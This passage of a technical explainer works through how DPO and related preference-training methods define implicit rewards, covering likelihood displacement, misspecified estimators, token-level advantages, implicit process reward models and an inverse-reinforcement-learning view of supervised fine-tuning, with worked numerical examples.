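| Response | Reference probability | Model 1 | Implicit reward | Model 2 | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
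| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.069 | 0.0625 | −0.208 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.069 | 0.15 | −0.069 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.029 | 0.7875 | 0.137 |

In Model 2, the preferred response B has lost half its probability. The model now produces C most of the time, although no labeler saw C, and C has the highest implicit reward. An explicit reward model could lower its scores for A and B without changing its score for C, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability A and B lose must go to other responses.

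Something like Model 2 is common in practice. As the training loss falls, the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls too, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The paper regards this as benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and as catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

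Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the initial supervised fine-tuning. To test whether it can occur without these factors, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03 during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. This was harmless, because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the tokens that became more likely. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

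The explanation is in the network's last layer. The model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token has its own vector, the unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. A training step with "No" as the preferred response and "Never" as the rejected one moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No's vector minus Never's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, including whatever makes both of them negative answers.

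In an invented example with two dimensions, the first stands for negation and the second for emphasis. The vector for "No" is (1, 0), for "Never" (1, 1) and for "Yes" (−1, −0.5). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1). A unit step in this direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 1, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. The step makes the model less emphatic, which favors "Yes" because it is the least emphatic of the three tokens. Once "Never" has little probability left, further steps mainly move probability from "No" to "Yes".

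For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The derivation assumes that hidden embeddings can be trained freely, which is not true in a real network, so the researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each group came from a different part of the score's range. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

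Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, but both models ended up refusing fewer. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a separate reward model chose between answers of the same kind. Because the models already refused often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No competing goal can explain the drop, because the refusal was preferred in every pair that contained one refusal and one non-refusal.

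Many of the responses that gained probability were compliant answers to unsafe requests, so their implicit rewards were positive. Someone who reads rewards from the model and takes the log-ratio at face value might conclude that the developers rewarded compliance.

Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again above that. Displacement also disappeared when human raters had labeled pairs generated by a varied set of other models. These experiments used small models and a narrow dataset, and Razin and colleagues grant that DPO's success in general instruction following suggests displacement is often harmless there.

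The problem was still unsolved in 2026. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for methods of this type and links it to pairs of similar responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes several patterns. In one, both responses lose probability. In another, probability concentrates on outputs the model already favored. In a third, the probability of already unlikely text falls disproportionately.

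Proposed fixes differ in what they assume about responses outside the data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to a lack of normalization, which leaves the loss unable to account for those responses. It adds a term that encourages the policy to preserve the combined probability of the two responses in a pair. In the example, A and B together would stay at 0.80, with B at about 0.56 and A at 0.24, and C would stay at 0.20. This rules out Model 2, but it also discourages the policy from taking probability away from C, even if C is worse than both A and B.

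*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty and no longer requires f to be convex. Without convexity, f′ can fall as a response becomes more likely, so an inspector extracting the reward might need to know the penalty just to rank two responses.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering out difficult pairs and introduces MixDPO, which trains on them within a curriculum. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed two earlier methods that add a term to the DPO loss. That comparison measures the trained models' performance, not whether the preferred responses kept their probability.

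### A network that cannot express every reward

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible prompts and responses. Changing any parameter changes the probabilities of many responses at once. A given network can therefore represent only a small subset of all reward functions as implicit rewards, and the reward function behind the preference labels will usually lie outside that subset.

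Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Write n(x, y, y′) for the number of times the data compare y and y′ on prompt x. With enough labels per comparison, DPO selects, from the rewards r that the network can express, the one that minimizes

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( P*(y preferred to y′ | x) ‖ P_r(y preferred to y′ | x) )

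where P* is the true preference probability and P_r is the one that r predicts. If the network can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts n make no difference. If it cannot, some comparisons have to fit badly, and the counts decide which ones. Two developers with the same labelers, the same network and unlimited data can end up with different rewards because one of them asked about some pairs more often.

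In the worst case this reverses a preference. Gopalan and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and three responses, here called D, E and F, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives D, E and F probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives all three the same probability. Making D more likely makes E less likely, so the policy cannot favor both D and E over F.

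If nearly all the comparisons are between D and F, the labels mostly show that D is better than F. The only way to fit this is to raise θ, which lowers the probability of E, the best response. If nearly all the comparisons are between D and E, θ falls and E gains. The following table works this out for β = 10:

| Comparisons in the data | θ | P(D) | P(E) | P(F) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
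| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Almost all D against F | 0.10 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.97 |
| Almost all D against E | −0.05 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.02 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.04 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 2.01 |

In the second row, training on accurate preferences makes the model worse than it was at the start. The analysis assumes unlimited labels from a perfect Bradley–Terry model and training that finds the exact minimum, so neither noise nor the optimizer can be the cause. RLHF with the true reward would choose a θ of about −0.05 regardless of the counts.

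The comparison favors RLHF, though, because it assumes that the first stage has already learned the reward accurately. A real explicit reward model is also a finite network and can misfit in ways that depend on the data. The general results also hold only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model. With a β of 0.1, a model can move far outside that region. The example therefore proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens in language models.

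Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training pairs. These numbers can represent the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty restricts them to values that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did best when the models were trained on pairs from MMLU-Pro itself, with 52.0% against 46.6% for DPO. The gains are consistent with the theory, but extra trainable numbers could help for other reasons, and the experiments do not rule this out.

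Limited capacity can distort an extracted reward even when training has found the best policy available. In the example with D, E and F, AuxDPO would reach θ = −0.05, where the log-ratios give rewards of about −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding values of δ such as 2.5, 2.5 and 1 gives the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Someone with just the trained model and its reference can recover only the log-ratio rewards, which correctly put E first but wrongly rank F above D. RLHF with the true reward leads to the same policy and therefore to the same error.

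### Preferred responses that stay less likely

People often describe preference training as teaching a model to give better responses a higher probability. Chen and colleagues tested this by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy instead compares the responses' log-ratios to the reference model, so the two measures can disagree.

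On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of compared responses, four openly available chat models, two of them trained with DPO, had ranking accuracies between 40% and 42%. These accuracies are low partly because labelers tend to prefer longer, and so less probable, responses. With length normalization, they were 53% or 54%. Chen and colleagues then used the formula for the optimal policy to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would achieve. Without length normalization, the median over a range of β values was between 93% and 99%, depending on the model.

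Researchers ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's dialogue data, three times each. They followed 1,000 of the training pairs through training, separating those the reference model had ranked correctly from those it had not. With Pythia, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had become correctly ranked. Training mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

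The loss function accounts for this. Let c be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(βc)

If the reference model favors the worse response by c = 10 in log-probability, the loss on that pair at β = 0.1 has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the trained model favors the better one. For c = 30, it has to fall to 0.05. If both responses have 200 tokens, an average difference of 16% in the probability of each token is enough to produce c = 30. Many such pairs would stay in the wrong order even under perfect training. If 80% of labelers prefer the better response, the optimal policy shifts the log-odds by only 13.9, so the order doesn't change for any pair with a larger c.

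The implicit reward, by contrast, ranks a pair correctly as soon as the loss on that pair drops below log 2, so low ranking accuracy is not evidence that the implicit reward is poor.

High ranking accuracy is not obviously desirable, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Early in the training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the reward gaps too much damages abilities the model acquired in pre-training.

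When a pair has only one preference label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows without limit, but training stops at a finite gap. The size of that gap depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and how easily the network can tell the two responses apart. It may be a poor measure of how strongly people preferred one response, so the order of two implicit rewards is probably more informative than the distance between them.

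### What the log-ratio still represents

Even with these departures, a trained DPO model is exactly optimal for its implicit reward. In the second row of the table for D, E and F, however, the implicit rewards are about 0.97, −1.03 and −0.03, so the best response has the lowest reward.

An explicit reward model with a separate score for each response would have recovered the true order from the same data if D against E and E against F appeared often enough to estimate. Real reward models are less flexible than this and make errors too, but their scores do not have to form a probability distribution over text, so raising one score does not require lowering others. The two kinds of model can therefore learn different rewards from the same comparisons, especially for responses that the comparisons never included.

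## From a score for the whole response to a score for each token

The implicit reward of a response, β log(π/π_ref), is a sum with one log-ratio per token. DPO fits only the total, and its original derivation treats a response as a single action, so it gives the separate terms no meaning. In "From r to Q*", Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived DPO again for the token-level decision process. In their derivation, each term is an advantage, the amount by which choosing that token changes the expected remaining reward.

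### The log-ratio of one token

Suppose that choosing token a in state s earns a reward r(s, a), which may be zero for every token except the last. The policy also pays the KL penalty at each token. The soft value V(s) is the expected total of future rewards minus penalties from state s onward, under the optimal policy. The soft Q-value Q(s, a) is the same total once the policy has committed to token a, leaving out the penalty for a itself. Appending a token always leads to a known next state s′, so

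Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

with V equal to zero once the response has ended. This is the soft Bellman equation for text generation.

Choosing the next token is now a small version of the problem that DPO solves for whole responses. The policy maximizes

Σ_a π(a | s) · [ Q(s, a) − β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) ]

and the solution has the same form as before, with Q in place of the reward:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

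The highest attainable value is β log Z(s), which is therefore V(s). Taking logarithms gives

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The difference Q − V is the advantage. (The formulas in *From r to Q* look slightly different because they include β log π_ref in Q, but they lead to the same log-ratio.)

When we add up the log-ratios of a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving

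Σ_t β log( π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − V(x)

V(x) is the soft value of the prompt. It equals β log Z(x) in the original derivation and cancels from the DPO loss in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that log-ratios can replace any per-token reward without changing the optimal policy or the preferences between complete responses.

### Reward or advantage

Suppose somebody asks for the capital of Australia and the response consists of "Probably", "Sydney" and the end-of-sequence token. At β = 1, the log-ratios are 0.2, −1.5 and 0.3. The last two columns of the table show one reward that would produce these log-ratios. This reward is given only for the finished answer, and the soft value of the prompt is zero.

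| Token | Log-ratio | Running total | Reward for the token | Soft value after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "Sydney" | −1.5 | −1.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| End of sequence | 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The −1.5 means that the trained model is 0.22 times as likely as the reference model to write "Sydney" at this point. If the model is optimal for the reward in the table, "Sydney" also reduces the expected outcome by 1.5. The reward itself applies the whole penalty at the end-of-sequence token, not at "Sydney". The end-of-sequence token still has a positive log-ratio because the answer was already wrong by then, and stopping was slightly better than the alternatives, such as adding a false explanation. Similarly, the 0.2 for "Probably" means that answers beginning this way have a slightly better expected outcome, not that the word improved this answer.

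But we can also take 0.2, −1.5 and 0.3 as the rewards. If we work back from the end of the response, the sum Z(s) at each state is then the sum of the trained model's probabilities, which is 1, so every soft value is β log 1 = 0. A token's reward, Q-value and advantage are then the same number, and the log-ratio can correctly be called either a reward or an advantage. For the reward in the table, the log-ratio is only an advantage. It would equal a token's reward only if the soft value were the same before and after that token. The two rewards differ by reward shaping, so we can't tell from the trained model's probabilities which one a developer used.

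Papers use both names, sometimes for the same formula. *AgentRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for agents, calls the log-ratio a process reward and defines process reward as advantage.

As with whole responses, the average log-ratio over the tokens that the reference model would write is negative wherever the two models differ, so zero is not a neutral score, and a slightly negative log-ratio on an ordinary word is not evidence of a penalty. Rafailov and colleagues use this negative average to explain why implicit rewards often fall during training. When they fine-tuned a model on preferred responses before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined. Without the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

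### Finding the tokens that matter

Credit assignment means working out which actions were responsible for a reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO can do this by training Pythia 2.8B on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In one post, a job applicant had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers edited a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the edited words. The second error stood out too, even though it came after the first.

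This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it consists of a few examples with deliberately planted errors. The researchers describe it as qualitative and call for larger studies.

They also tested a consequence of the cancellation. If the log-ratios are advantages, searching for the most probable text under the trained policy is equivalent to searching for text with a high reward, using the soft value to judge unfinished responses. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of one. Keeping five improved win rates on 256 test prompts by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which they interpret as over-optimization of the learned reward.

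### Step scores from final answers

Token scores have an obvious use in mathematical reasoning. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step, so it can show where a solution went wrong. Step labels take a lot of work to produce, though, even when the labeling is automatic. Math-Shepherd, an automatic method, samples several continuations from each step and checks how many reach the correct answer. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations.

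Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train only on whether the final answer is correct. They use β log(π/π_ref) for the complete solution as the outcome reward and fit it with one of several losses. The simplest is cross-entropy:

L_CE = −E[ l · log σ( r̂(x, y) ) + (1 − l) · log( 1 − σ( r̂(x, y) ) ) ]

where l is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Unlike DPO, this loss doesn't need pairs. After training, the score of a step is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit process reward model.

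Their justification is that the running total q_t of the log-ratios up to token t satisfies

q_t = β log E[ exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) ]

The average is over the complete solutions that the reference model would write from that point. If half of them had an implicit reward of 0.1 and the other half −0.1, the running total would be 0.066 at β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments. This is between the average of 0 and the maximum of 0.1. Yuan and colleagues argue that this intermediate value may be more accurate than sampled step labels. A label based on the average is too low for a good step if the sampling model is too weak to finish the problem, and a label that counts any success is too high for a bad step.

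However, the proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so the formula holds for any two language models, trained or not. The running total summarizes the *learned* reward of possible continuations, and experiments must test whether that reward reflects correctness on unfamiliar solutions.

Cross-entropy also conflicts with the normalization of implicit rewards. If the reference model already solves a problem 90% of the time, training can raise the total probability of its correct solutions by at most 11%, from 90% to 100%. At β = 0.05, their average implicit reward is then at most about 0.005, which corresponds to a predicted 50.1% chance of being correct. Training can still raise the scores of the few solutions in the dataset by lowering the scores of other correct ones.

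Yuan and colleagues collected 33,000 math problems and eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained copies of the same model on the results. Three models, including the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reward model chose the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. In the following table, NCA and KTO are other losses for training on preferences or labels. The last row uses the untrained model's log-probabilities without a reference model.

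| Training loss | Accuracy of the chosen solutions | Accuracy when the reward model solves the problems |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| None | 45.8% | 45.2% |

The three generating models averaged 39.1% without any selection. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd labels reached 47.8%, but collecting its data and training it took 38.8 times as much computation as they did for the cross-entropy version. Adding step labels to the implicit model did not improve it further, although Yuan and colleagues caution that their labels were noisy.

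Selecting solutions by the original model's log-probabilities achieved more than half of DPO's gain over no selection. Training on correctness added 4.6 percentage points, but the model became much worse at solving the problems itself. A network can therefore be a useful implicit reward model and a poor policy at the same time. The experiment tests step scores only by using them to choose among whole solutions, so it doesn't show that they locate errors.

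### Updating the scores during reinforcement learning

A process reward model can also guide reinforcement learning, where a single score for a long solution gives little information about individual steps. But as the policy changes, it writes solutions unlike those the reward model was trained on and may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Producing new step labels to retrain the reward model would take a lot of work or computation. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) reports that methods that estimate step labels need about ten times as many sampled solutions as methods that use final answers.

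Their method, PRIME, updates an implicit process reward model during training. The current policy writes several solutions to each problem, and an automatic checker marks the final answers. PRIME uses these marks to update the reward model, then computes a reward for each token from the model's log-ratios. The policy update combines the token rewards with the checker's mark, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). It uses a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each solution with the average of the others for the same problem. The reward model needs no separate training phase before reinforcement learning.

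In experiments starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved average performance on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the SFT model. Cui and colleagues report that the final model outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks using 10% as much training data. Part of the 15.1% gain came from the checker's marks, which would have improved the model even without token rewards.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, compared PRIME with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which used only the checker's marks. Averaged over five math benchmarks, PRIME scored 15.2% against GRPO's 14.5% with Qwen3-0.6B, and 34.4% against 33.5% with Qwen3-8B. It did slightly worse than GRPO with Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. These differences are small and come from single training runs, and the algorithms differ in more than their token rewards, so the comparison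 is little evidence of a large benefit from implicit step scores.

PRIME works only with outcomes that are either right or wrong, according to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025). That paper's method instead compares pairs of attempts at a task and assigns a log-ratio to each of the agent's actions. The reference model is the policy from before the latest update, so the score measures change from recent behavior rather than from the SFT model.

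### Training on every prefix

Gao and colleagues object that implicit process reward models learn from whole solutions but are then used to score parts of them. Under cross-entropy, a wrong answer with log-ratios of 0.2, −1.5 and 0.3 has the same loss as one with −1.0, 0 and 0, because both sum to −1.0. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lowering the probability of a formatting habit that happens to be common in wrong solutions.

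This is consistent with the advantage formula. If training determined the implicit reward of every possible response, it would also determine the log-ratio of every token. In practice, a long partial solution often appears in only one training example, so its token scores depend on how the network generalizes. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that token-level implicit rewards can fit their training data well but often generalize poorly.

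Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it on every prefix, meaning every partial solution. For a prefix of t tokens, the score is the average log-ratio so far, multiplied by β:

v_t = (β/t) · Σ_{i≤t} log( π(y_i | s_i) / π_ref(y_i | s_i) )

The loss pushes this score above a margin for every prefix of a correct solution and below the negative of that margin for every prefix of an incorrect one. In the Sydney example, the three scores at β = 1 are 0.2, −0.65 and −0.33, and training would lower all of them. Correct answers that begin with "Probably" would raise the first score, so it should come to reflect how often answers that begin this way are correct. Gao and colleagues call the method an implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM).

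The labels are noisy because a solution may contain a mistake and still reach the correct answer. The chance of success also depends on which policy completes the solution, so the scores can become outdated as that policy changes.

To test whether the scores find errors, Gao and colleagues used ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with known mistakes. Its solutions are in a different format from the training data, which had tagged reasoning steps. The table gives average F1 scores, for which 100 would be perfect:

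| Base model | DPO | Implicit process reward model | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

The advantage was much smaller when choosing among complete solutions in the training format. With Qwen3-8B, IPVRM averaged 46.8% and the older implicit model averaged 46.7%. A model can therefore rank whole solutions well even if its step scores are unreliable.

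Better step scores also helped in reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO reached an average of 14.5% using the checker alone. Adding scores from the older implicit model reduced this to 13.3%, while adding IPVRM scores raised it to 16.3%. Also updating other likely tokens at each position gave the best result, 16.7%. This is possible because one pass through the network produces log-ratios for the entire vocabulary. On Llama-3.2-3B, the gain was smaller, from 9.8% with the checker alone to 10.3% with the full method.

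With Llama-3.2-1B, simple updates to the reward model during training reduced its accuracy almost to chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues made the updates stable by adjusting the loss for each problem's difficulty and giving more weight to rare outcomes.

Even with IPVRM, the score of a single token barely predicted whether a solution would succeed. The researchers stopped Qwen3-0.6B at random points in its solutions, tried the five most probable next tokens and completed the solution once from each. Across 2,500 branches, the correlation between the token's score and success was 0.02. A low correlation is unsurprising because one completion is a noisy measure of a token's effect. The size of the accumulated score predicted success somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gao and colleagues conclude that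 token scores are useful as local training signals but are not estimates of long-term success.

### Token scores that change during training

Which tokens have the largest log-ratios also depends on when training stops. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked the absolute size of each token's log-ratio through a DPO run. Of the tokens in the top fifth early in training, 56% were also in the top fifth late in training. That is well above the 20% expected by chance, but highlighting the top tokens in a response would still give noticeably different results at the two checkpoints.

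Earlier work had found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute such noise to early training, because the ranking of tokens gradually became more similar to the final one. But the final ranking always matches itself perfectly, so the comparison cannot show that the ranking would have stayed the same with further training.

Log-ratios also fluctuated more where the reference model was uncertain about the next token. Across positions, the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the variance of the log-ratio over later checkpoints was 0.86. A log-ratio of −1.5 is therefore likely to be more stable if the reference model put most of its probability on one token than if it spread it over many. The relationship was weaker for tokens with large log-ratios, which someone reading the scores would notice first.

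Se-DPO uses both measurements to weight each token in the DPO loss. A small network computes the weights from the size of the log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty, and updates them throughout training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and preference labels from a reward model called ArmoRM, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8% for DPO to 50.6%. Calculating the weights once and freezing them gave only 41.2%. But on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers individually, the score fell from 8.2 for DPO to 6.9, below the original model's 7.9. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this trade-off.

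The weighted log-ratios no longer add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normalizing terms at different positions no longer cancel exactly. Someone who applies the usual formula to the trained model still gets a reward for which that model is optimal, but it is not the quantity that Se-DPO fitted to the preferences.

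## How imitation learning defines a reward

DPO's derivation, which starts from the KL-regularized objective, links it to a reward. SFT has no such derivation, and its loss doesn't compare responses. The argument that SFT also learns a reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). One standard IRL method for inferring a reward from an expert's behavior is the same calculation as SFT when the behavior is writing text.

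### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which rules out the always-zero reward by assuming that the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, state the problem for language models as

max over r, min over π: E_E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ_t ( r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(· | s_t)) ) ]

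E_E is the average over the expert's responses, and E_π is the average over the policy's. H is the policy's entropy, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is highest when all tokens are equally likely, and α sets the size of the entropy bonus. For a given reward, the inner minimization finds the policy with the highest reward and entropy bonus combined. The outer maximization finds the reward under which the expert does best relative to that policy.

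Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers of one token each, and that the expert writes "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. With α = 1, the best policy for any pair of rewards is their softmax, and its reward plus entropy is log(exp(r_yes) + exp(r_no)). The objective depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

| r_yes − r_no | Best policy's probability of "yes" | Objective |
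|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
| 1.39 | 80% | −0.50 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | −2.00 |

The best reward gap is log 4, or about 1.39, because it makes the expert's own behavior optimal. A zero reward no longer fits, and neither does a reward with the right order but the wrong scale.

The entropy bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. The soft values and Q-values of the token-level process therefore also apply here, with V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α).

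### Matching the expert's visits

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the same problem in terms of occupancy measures. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is how often a policy π is expected to reach state s and take action a there. A language model can reach a given text from a prompt in only one way, so ρ_π(s, a) is the probability that it writes s and then a.

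A policy's expected reward is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, written ⟨ρ_π, r⟩. With an optional penalty ψ(r) on the reward, the problem becomes

max over r, min over π: ⟨ρ_E − ρ_π, r⟩ − α H(π) − ψ(r)

where H(π) now adds up the entropy over a whole response. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates their result, solving for the reward and then for its optimal policy is equivalent to solving

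min over π: ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − α H(π), with ψ*(z) = max over r of ⟨z, r⟩ − ψ(r)

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ and measures how far the policy's visits are from the expert's. Without a penalty on the reward, any mismatch makes ψ* infinite, because the reward for a token that the policy writes less often than the expert does can grow without limit. The policy therefore has to match the expert exactly.

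Ho and Ermon considered exact matching impractical. A finite set of demonstrations leaves most states and actions with a count of zero, so the policy would have to avoid all of them simply because the data are limited. Their alternative, GAIL, chooses ψ so that the mismatch becomes the performance of a classifier D:

max over D: E_E[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

The classifier is trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy is trained to produce actions that the classifier labels as the expert's. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), this amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures minus an entropy bonus. The method tolerates small mismatches, but it requires sampling from the policy throughout training and balancing the two networks against each other. Another approach restricts the reward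 to weighted sums of a few features. Ho and Ermon note that it handles large problems but often fails to reproduce the expert unless the features are carefully designed.

SFT corresponds to the exact matching that Ho and Ermon rejected. A network that can represent any distribution minimizes the SFT loss by reproducing the demonstrations in the same proportions as the data and generating nothing else. Real networks end training with a loss well above this minimum, and they generalize to texts that resemble the demonstrations.

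### From rewards to Q-values

Solving the max–min problem directly would mean training a new policy for every candidate reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid this by searching over Q-functions. Given a Q-function, the optimal policy is a softmax and the reward follows from the soft Bellman equation:

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α )

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

The second formula is the inverse soft Bellman operator for text. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function and vice versa, so searching over Q-functions excludes no reward.

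The reduction to SFT takes three steps. For a given reward, the competitor's best total of reward and entropy is the soft value of the prompt, V(s_1). Without a penalty on the reward, the problem is then

max over r: E_E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] − E[ V(s_1) ]

Replacing the reward with its expression in terms of Q gives

max over Q: E_E[ Σ_t ( Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ) ] − E[ V(s_1) ]

The sum subtracts the value of every state after the first, and the last term subtracts the value of the first. Since the value is zero once the response has ended, we can pair each remaining value with the token that the expert chose in that state:

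max over Q: E_E[ Σ_t ( Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) ) ] = max over Q: α E_E[ Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

This is the SFT loss multiplied by −α. At α = 1, the policy is the ordinary softmax of Q, so the model's logits serve as the Q-values.

Papers usually list deterministic transitions, no discounting and no reward regularizer as conditions for this result, but the first two matter less than the third. With random transitions, the identity would still hold on average, but not for each demonstration. Discounting would give later tokens less weight in the likelihood. A reward regularizer would add a term that does not cancel, so the objective would no longer be SFT.

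For a worked example, take a model whose vocabulary consists of "Canberra", "Sydney" and an end-of-sequence token. Asked for the capital of Australia, it assigns them logits of 2, 1 and 0. After "Canberra" the logits are 0, 0 and 3, and after "Sydney" they are all 0. At α = 1, the two one-word answers have the following rewards:

| Answer | Token | Logit | Soft value after the token | Log-probability | Reward |
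|---|---|---|---|---|---|
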